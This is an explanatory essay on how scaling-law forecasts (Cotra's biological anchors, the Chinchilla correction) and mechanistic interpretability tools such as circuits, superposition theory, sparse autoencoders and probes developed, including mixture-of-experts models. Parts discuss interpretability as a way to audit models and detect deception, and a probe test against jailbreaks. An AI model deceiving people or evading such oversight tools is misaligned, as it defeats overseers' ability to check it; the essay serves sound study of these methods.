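The best-known safety document to use Kaplan's results was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Cotra tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that would speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra's technical advisers included Dario Amodei, who had also guided the Kaplan project, and Kaplan and colleagues thanked Cotra for comments on their drafts.

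Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* says that Cotra's draft probably had a major influence on many safety researchers and that, anecdotally, people had already used its results in AI governance work. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the draft the most informative forecast the blog's author knew of.

Cotra considered several ways to estimate the compute needed and gave most weight to a comparison with the human brain. The comparison relied on an explicit architecture forecast that the model would have about as many parameters as a scaled-up version of the largest networks of 2020.

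1. **Computation.** Cotra assumed that the model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of work at human speed, ten times the central estimate for the brain.
2. **Parameters.** Existing networks did between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, and a model working at human speed might need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second. This allowed anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred the estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.
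3. **Data.** The number of data points needed was K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters. In one worked case Cotra used 1,700 × P^0.8.
4. **Horizon.** Each data point takes some time to yield useful feedback. For predicting the next word, this "effective horizon" might be a second. For learning to run a long research project it might be years.

Training compute is then the FLOP per second, times the horizon in seconds, times the number of data points. Cotra's worked case was a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. It would need perhaps 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per second and a horizon of an hour. The product is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at Cotra's prices. (Cotra's written sum has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the result matches 3 billion.)

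For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the same formula gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP for a one-second horizon and 2 × 10³⁸ for a one-year horizon. Cotra's own medians ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸. The horizon, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty, accounts for nearly all of that range. After adding forecasts of spending, hardware prices and better algorithms, Cotra reached a median date of 2052.

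Kaplan's results entered Cotra's forecast at the third step, in the exponent 0.8. This is close to Kaplan's finding that data must grow as about P^0.74 to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training text too specifically. Kaplan's better-known rule for splitting compute would have data grow only as P^0.37 (0.27 divided by 0.73). Under the Chinchilla rule, the exponent should be 1, so Cotra's forecast took on less of the error than it would have under Kaplan's better-known rule.

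Jacob Hilton worked out the effect of the correction in a forum thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) started under the title of the Chinchilla paper. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, raising the exponent that relates training data to model size from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Training would take ten times the compute and become affordable a few years later than with the old exponent.

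Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the news should bring the date forward, since developers had just learned how to get better models from the same compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real date but explained why Cotra's calculation moved the other way. Cotra had set the number of parameters by reference to the brain, so improvements to smaller models could not reduce the size required. Chinchilla only raised the amount of data needed to train a model of that size. nostalgebraist added that Cotra had allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1 and above, which made the correction less important.

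Cotra had assumed that models would become capable at a certain size. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so size alone was a poor measure of how capable a model would be. This was a weakness in the forecast's structure, separate from any error in the exponent.

### What Cotra revised

Two years after the draft, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which moved the median from 2052 to about 2040. Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason for later dates, because a brain-sized model would need more data, but other changes outweighed it.

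The most important change was that Cotra lowered the bar for a transformative model. Cotra had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. Such a model could be smaller and would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. The need for efficient learning had been the main reason to expect long horizons, and Cotra no longer thought it applied to the first transformative models, despite having seen little evidence that efficient learning now took less compute to train.

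By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many people. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from that year, traces most of the miss to algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result from less compute. Cotra had expected improvements of about 30% a year and had said that this was the part of the model with the least research behind it. The measured rate was about 200%. Together with spending and hardware, "effective compute" grew 10.7-fold a year where Cotra's figures implied 3.6-fold. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200, while the wrong data exponent accounted for a factor of about 10, in the opposite direction. (The Chinchilla split was itself one of the improvements that made compute go further.)

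The retrospective judges Cotra's broader assumption, that progress would come from scaling up existing methods, more favorably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued that some new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift had happened by 2026, and counts models that reason at length before answering as a smaller change. Cotra's forecast was evidently right about the general method, though badly wrong about size and dates.

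### Timelines more than methods

Parameter counts also mattered to people who tracked AI progress. Nardo discusses a 2021 analysis in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues extrapolated the historical growth in parameters, justifying their choice of measure partly by citing Kaplan. Nardo argues that after Chinchilla, such forecasts should show a sudden drop in model size followed by slower growth.

Plans for interpretability and human oversight relied much less on these numbers. The agendas of 2016 to 2018 do not depend on any particular parameter count. Reward modelling, for instance, works the same way at any model size. OpenAI automated the explanation of neurons with very large networks in mind, but such networks already existed, and the Chinchilla rule gave no reason to expect them to disappear.

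A wrong forecast of model size would mainly have affected the resources such a project planned for. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its neurons increase more slowly than its parameters, so a plan made for 27 trillion parameters would have allowed for about 6.5 times as many neurons as a 1.6-trillion-parameter model has. The method would still work the same way on either model.

The error could still have affected methods indirectly, since a researcher who expects 30 years may choose slower, more theoretical work than one who expects ten. But the scaling law made Cotra's dates only a few years earlier. The estimate of algorithmic progress did much more to mislead anyone who chose slow work because of the 2052 median.

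### Smaller models, trained for longer

The correction soon led to another forecast. In the essay *chinchilla's wild implications*, nostalgebraist argued that data had become the main limit on language models, and that with enough data there would be no reason to train models with 500 billion parameters, let alone a trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues had made the more careful claim that a trillion parameters was unlikely to be the best choice for a developer with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP.

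Data turned out to be less scarce than some expected. A reader of Cotra's update cited nostalgebraist's estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available. Nardo calculated that, if this were the limit, developers who followed the Chinchilla rule would reach it in December 2023. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, allows a rare test of both rules because Meta published its size and the amount of data used to train it. It was a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and training it took about 120 times as much compute as training GPT-3. For that much compute, Kaplan's rule, starting from GPT-3, predicts 5.8 trillion parameters. The Chinchilla rule predicts about 560 billion, which is much closer but still too high.

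Developers have a good reason to go below the Chinchilla size, because the rule minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model, which depends on the number of parameters. Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's, could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many. Training would take 30% more compute, but each token in use would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have taken less compute in total. A service with 100 million users who each received 1,000 tokens a day would reach that number in less than four weeks.

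This trade stops working below about 11 billion parameters. Below that size, the formula's penalty for small size alone exceeds Chinchilla's combined penalties for size and data, so no amount of similar data would bring the model's loss down to Chinchilla's. Developers who want a cheap model may accept the higher loss. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio.

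Little public information exists about the size of the leading models of 2026. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count in 2023, and most leading closed models since then have been released without one. Total counts can also mislead, because mixture-of-experts models, which had passed a trillion parameters by 2021, have far fewer active for each token. Outsiders with an estimate of a model's training compute can roughly infer its parameter count. A dense model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have about 2.9 trillion parameters if trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about 900 billion if trained on 200.

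## Interpretability plans for ever larger dense networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network's parameters and activations carry out, much as a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Network size mattered more to this plan than to reward modelling, because a person or a program has to read every part. The plan also depended on the parts staying readable in whatever kind of network developers built next.

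### Reading an image network neuron by neuron

The programme took shape at OpenAI, in a team led by Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described their findings from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that networks consist of features, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that each feature is a direction in a layer's activations, either a single neuron or a weighted combination of several. They also proposed that the connections between features form circuits, which a person can read as algorithms. They suspected that similar features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality. They labelled all these claims speculative.

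The team's best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Images generated to activate these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves. When the researchers slowly rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector's response weakened as the response of the detector for the next angle grew. The weights also made sense, since a curve detector gets its input largely from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve and negative weights for curves that face the opposite way. The researchers then set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original.

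Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and already considered them a major challenge. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them represents 25 connections that researchers cannot consider separately. In one case they saw how polysemantic neurons arose. One layer had a dedicated car detector, which responded to windows above wheels, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

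The plan depended on architecture because it relied on universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features. The team had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several image networks of different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal. If universality was mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year."

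### What Olah expected of stronger models

A few months before *Zoom In*, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) described how Olah expected interpretability to change as models became more capable. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled ones. Olah expected still stronger models to have clearer concepts, and had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less advanced image network. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

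Olah believed that with enough effort, researchers could turn a network into code that people could understand, even if they had to inspect every neuron. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, another member of the team, said a faithful version should be able to replace the original without changing the final accuracy. For safety, Olah mainly wanted to use such tools to audit a model before release. The team practised with a game in which one researcher altered a network and another had to find the change by examining only its internals.

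In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called the account "pretty accurate". In a later review there, Daniel Filan thought the evidence was weak. Filan argued that even if a network uses concepts people would understand, those concepts may be hard to recover from its neurons and weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain. Filan also did not expect inspecting every neuron by hand to scale.

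Olah's forecast was about capability, and it gave researchers a reason to think their task might become easier as models grew. Unlike the forecast, the tools depended on particular network designs.

### The move to transformers

By 2021 Olah had joined Anthropic, where the group had turned to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started again with very small transformers, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with both attention and a feed-forward block.

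Researchers found a circuit in two-layer models that they could explain completely. Each attention layer contains several heads, which independently select earlier tokens to take information from. A head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses these marks to find an earlier place where the current token appeared, and copies the token that came next. If a text has already mentioned Mary Shelley, this pair of heads makes "Shelley" more likely the next time "Mary" appears. The heads could even continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, so they did not depend on which words usually go together. The researchers also found many induction heads in large models.

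Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach needed significant rethinking for language models. Image networks have nothing resembling an attention head. The layers of a transformer also communicate through a shared vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Rotating this vector and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to have a meaning of its own. The residual stream also receives output from far more neurons than it has entries. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the ratio is about 100 to 1.

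Researchers had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of image networks, and much of their technique did not carry over when the architecture changed to transformers. The general approach still applied, and the transformer's simple additive structure made some of its parts easier to analyse mathematically.

The feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a transformer's parameters and which the group had left out, were a larger problem. Elhage and colleagues said that the clearest way forward required neurons that people could interpret individually, and that they had found little success in looking for them. The obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which the team had described in 2020 and which were now much more common. The change of architecture cannot explain the difficulty, because feed-forward blocks have ordinary neurons, each with its own activation function, just as image networks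 do.

### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how neurons come to have several meanings. Its input, x, is a list of artificial features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

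h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features the researchers designated as more important.

If five features are active all the time and a network has only two numbers to store them in, it stores the two most important at right angles and leaves out the other three. If the features are rarely active, it can store all five as directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

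Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a false signal of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) in each of its two neighbours and −0.81 in each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative signals, and a negative constant in b can cancel the 0.31. Serious errors occur mainly when several features are active together. If each feature is active one time in 20, a given pair is active together only one time in 400, so the network gains more from storing extra features than it loses to confusion. Without ReLU, storing extra features brings no such gain, so the network keeps only two, however rare they are.

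Language contains many rare features. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example, since language models know of some of these researchers even though their names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens. This rarity may be why neurons were much harder to interpret in language models than in image networks. If so, the switch from images to text set the plan back more than the change in architecture did.

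The theory supports part of what Olah expected in 2019, because it also attributes muddled neurons to a lack of room. But it does not guarantee that larger networks will be clearer, since they may use the extra room to store more features.

Superposition was also an obstacle to the agenda's main contribution to safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model. Researchers could then try to establish, for instance, that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits, and perhaps catch problems nobody had thought to look for. If a network had no superposition, a list of its neurons would be a list of its features. Otherwise, researchers have to find the features some other way or build networks without superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less of it.

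### How a sparse autoencoder works

The Anthropic group tried to build networks in which each neuron had only one meaning, but gave up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

Training can favour a neuron that responds to two situations over a neuron that responds to one, because the first can give a lower loss. Suppose that a text contains four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token, and that the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns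 on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to architecture could not make a language model's neurons fully readable.

They turned instead to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations of a finished model into features. It works as follows.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one chosen place. Each recording is a vector, x.
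2. An encoder computes a strength for each feature i, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where eᵢ and bᵢ are learned. There are usually many more features than entries in x.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the recording as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Here dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and c is a learned constant vector.
4. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to minimise the loss.
5. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and try to describe what they have in common. They can also force a feature on or off and see how the model's behaviour changes.

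In the version that Anthropic used in 2024, the loss was:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the recording. The other term penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from only a few of them. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty merely by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The researchers choose λ, the weight of the penalty.

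The penalty also distorts the strengths that the autoencoder assigns to features. If a feature has a true strength of a, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to those of the other active features, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder assigns it a strength of a − λ/2. Every such feature comes out too weak, and any with a true strength below λ/2 gets a strength of zero. An autoencoder trained this way therefore loses some information, however many features it has.

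### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recordings, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Many of its features had a clear subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They also looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

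Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The researchers trained autoencoders of three sizes on activations from the residual stream halfway through the network. Many features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the autoencoder | Share that were dead | Features left |
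|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Increasing the number of features eightfold increased the number in use only about fourfold. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of unused features.

The features were often abstract. One responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Others related to security flaws in code, deception and seeking power. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can have a feature for lying without ever lying. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, arguing that most of the text that activates "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" has nothing to do with the bridge.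 Templeton and colleagues had noted that the feature also responded, more weakly, to other bridges and tourist attractions.

The results supported Olah's belief that a capable model would contain concepts people could recognise, and Filan's point that such concepts might be difficult to extract.

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in a single layer's activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. The kind of audit Elhage and colleagues had in mind would need a nearly complete list of features at every layer where something important might happen.

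Such a list would take a lot of compute to produce. With other settings fixed, the compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Anthropic did not disclose Claude's dimensions, but if its vectors had 4,096 entries, the largest autoencoder's encoder and decoder would together have about 275 billion parameters, more than all of GPT-3.

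The mistaken forecasts of parameter counts had little to do with the expense of autoencoders. An autoencoder's size depends on the width of the model's vectors and on how many features it has to find. A smaller model trained on more text has narrower vectors, so the autoencoder needs fewer parameters for each feature, but there may be just as many features to find. Researchers could not have learned that number from better forecasts of model size.

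### Setbacks on an ordinary dense model

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and at one point named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on whether the method helped with a practical task. They reasoned that if it was going to serve ambitious purposes later, it should already do something that simpler methods could not.

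The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. A standard method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. The weights come from labelled examples. The DeepMind team tested linear probes against probes limited to one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with fewer inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

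They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a test on unfamiliar data. That test included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters. The results were:

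- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data.
- A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training data.
- A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

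An ordinary probe also did worse on unfamiliar data when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The autoencoder had evidently lost information that mattered for the task, perhaps because of the penalty on active features.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data: harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Fixing this may have put the autoencoders at a slight disadvantage in the comparison, since ordinary probes might otherwise have learned the same false clue. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well, though they did not rule out that sparse autoencoders were useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they added that a low reconstruction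 loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Anthropic had used its training loss, which includes reconstruction error, to choose how to train the large autoencoders for Claude.

Smith and colleagues were troubled by their own experiment, but more so by other researchers' weak results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and by how rare clear successes were. They reduced their work on improving sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected the method to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, and thought that newer versions had fixed some of its faults. They also said it was hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

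Gemma 2 is a dense transformer, the kind of network researchers had developed the method for, and it is small compared with the leading models, so the result does not reflect a wrong forecast of architecture or size. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept. Both explanations concern the assumption that a model's knowledge divides neatly into sparse features.

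*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption by applying a sparse autoencoder to the features that another had found. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If features can be divided further, there may be no definitive list of them. Leask and colleagues suggested that researchers either look for the right units by other means or choose an autoencoder size to suit their task.

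Choosing the neuron as the basic unit had been a similar mistake, though perhaps a smaller one than it seemed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that a feed-forward block's own units are almost as easy to interpret as those of an autoencoder.

Anthropic's researchers met a further obstacle when they tried to connect features into circuits. They can trace why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, but to describe a circuit that holds for all prompts, they have to deal with interference weights, connections that exist only because features overlap in superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these weights a central issue for moving from single examples to the whole model. Because the problem follows from superposition, it too would have arisen even if developers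 had kept building the networks that researchers expected.

### Narrower aims

In its March 2025 report, the DeepMind team already distinguished between searching for a model's true concepts and building tools that are good enough for a given job. Late in 2025 it turned more generally to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which prioritises the second aim. Under this approach, the team judges a method by how well it works on a safety problem compared with simple alternatives such as linear probes. Its new topics included how a model changes during later training and how to interpret models that reason at length before answering. Reasoning models changed how AI works in a way that the circuits programme had not planned for, but the team gave its disappointing results as the reason for the new direction.

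Others kept the original aim. In its 2025 review, Arb Research says this kind of work is meant to improve safety by splitting a model's activations into basic components and using them to identify deception. In a version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* posted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues still say their work shows that sparse autoencoders can extract interpretable features from a large commercial model. The negative results concern how useful the features are and how much they leave out, so they do not contradict this claim.

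### Guide Labs and models trained to be readable

It is still unclear whether ordinary networks become easier or harder to interpret as they grow. OpenAI's neuron-explaining tool did worse on larger models, which counts against Olah's expectation, but that result covers only single neurons. In August 2026 Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, reported that models of its own design become easier to interpret as they grow.

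Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a change to training as well as to architecture. The company labels its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. It also adds a concept module between the body of the transformer and the final layer that predicts the next token. The module splits the vector it receives into three parts:

vector = labelled concepts + concepts the model discovered + remainder

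The final layer is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a prediction. During training, the model learns to predict text, to recognise the labelled concepts and to avoid storing the same information in both the labelled and the discovered concepts.

Guide Labs trained families of models over a thousandfold range of compute and measured four things: how accurately the module detected labelled concepts, how well it separated them from discovered ones, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how closely each learned concept matched its human label. All four improved with compute. Detection and separation depended mostly on the number of parameters, while agreement with human labels depended mostly on the amount of training text. Formulas that treated parameters and text separately explained 62% to 94% of the variation in these measures,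 compared with 49% to 75% for formulas that used only total compute. The company then used results from smaller models to forecast those of a model with 8 billion parameters. Three measures were close to the forecast, and separation was better than forecast.

These measures apply only to the module that Guide Labs built in. The transformer beneath it may still compute in superposition, and knowing which concepts reach the final layer does not explain how the earlier layers produced them. The list of labelled concepts also stays the same length as the models grow, so a larger model has more room for each concept, which Guide Labs suggests may explain the improvement. The list is about 350 times shorter than the list of live features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude, although the module can also learn further concepts of its own.

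The result is therefore weak support for Olah's expectation, which was about the concepts that networks form when nobody trains them to be readable. It does qualify Bricken and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that a new architecture would not be enough as long as a model learned only to predict text, because Guide Labs changed what its models learn to do. How much the approach matters for safety depends largely on whether the developers of the most capable models adopt it. Their models are far larger than any in the Guide Labs report.

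## Mixture-of-experts models and the assumption of density

Interpretability researchers developed most of their methods on dense networks, which use every parameter to process every token. Most leading models with public designs are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters on each token. This change might have helped the interpretability agenda, since Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022 that such models would have less superposition.

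### How a router chooses experts

A dense transformer has one feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Attention works as before. For a token with vector x, the layer does the following:

1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which gives a score sᵢ for each expert i.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores. The others do no work on this token.
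3. It turns the selected scores into weights that add up to one: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the selected experts.
4. Each selected expert computes an output Eᵢ(x), and the layer returns their weighted sum: y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

If k is 2 and the selected experts have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes a different design, in which the router computes weights over all the experts before discarding most of them, so the remaining weights add up to less than one. During training, the router can end up using only a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

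*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a design from Google DeepMind with 91.32 billion parameters, of which 11.42 billion are active. Each of its 28 layers has 64 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, so there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations of experts per layer.

The active figure is exactly one-eighth of the total, so the researchers seem to have divided the attention parameters by eight too. Every token uses all of those parameters, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Counting conventions also vary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters for a model with 31.75 billion total parameters, or 3.75 billion active parameters including the table that turns input tokens into vectors.

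### From research design to standard practice

The mixture-of-experts idea is much older than the transformer. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) traces it to work from 1991 in which a learned router divided inputs among specialised predictors. In January 2021 Google researchers published the Switch Transformer, which sent each token to a single expert and had up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Large mixture-of-experts models existed before Anthropic's researchers began reverse-engineering small dense transformers. But GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 405B were all dense, and a dense network was the simpler place to start.

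The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral in December 2023. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) says Mixtral was important because it showed that a conventional mixture-of-experts design could go from pretraining to practical use in a model anyone could download. It has 47 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Later models activate a smaller share of their parameters.

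| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 8 of 128 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | about 35 billion | about 3 billion | 8 of 256 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 2026 | about 26 billion | about 4 billion | 8 of 128 |

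Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that by April 2026 the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixture-of-experts models. That count excludes most closed models because their developers do not publish their designs.

Mixture-of-experts models made parameter counts a worse guide to capability. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. It outperformed the dense OLMo-3-7B on standard benchmarks but only roughly matched Qwen3.5-4B, a weaker result than its total parameter count would suggest.

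The active parameter count can instead understate a model's performance. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 364 million parameters reached a loss of 2.22, while a dense model with 104 million reached 2.45. The mixture-of-experts model used only about 3% more computation per token, so its inactive parameters evidently helped.

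### What had to change in the tools

OpenAI's neuron-explaining tool was made for a network with one feed-forward block per layer, used on every token. It could in principle explain the neurons inside experts, but there are many more of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists dimensions that imply about 4.7 million such neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with about 350,000 in the dense Qwen3-4B, which uses a similar amount of computation per token. The average expert in the larger model also receives only one token in 16, so researchers would need about 16 times as much text to observe each neuron as often as in a dense model.

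Sparse autoencoders needed less change because researchers can train them on the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, regardless of which experts have added to it. But a feature found there may combine the outputs of several experts, so researchers cannot tell from the feature alone which experts produced it.

Comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models took more adjustment. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features. They trained one model of each kind on about a billion tokens, both with five layers and the same number of active parameters. The standard method labelled many features as shared even though they pointed in unrelated directions in the two models.

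After changing the method, the researchers found 18,940 features shared by both models, 3,226 unique to the dense model and 910 unique to the mixture-of-experts model. They concluded that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. However, its unique features were active more often than the shared ones, which is odd for specialised features, and the researchers left interpreting the features to later work.

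The router caused a more basic problem for gradient-based methods. To find which parts of a network affect an answer, researchers can change each part and run the model again, or save time by estimating the effect from a gradient. The estimate works if the answer's score changes smoothly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change in one layer can make the router in a later layer select different experts, and the score may then jump.

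*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how far replacing experts in up to three layers would move a model's preference between two answers. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. On Qwen, a strong gradient-based method had an average error of 0.055 across 24 questions. When the researchers prevented later layers from switching experts, the error fell to 0.00025, although the replacements still had 91% of their usual effect. Taking more gradient samples barely reduced the error.

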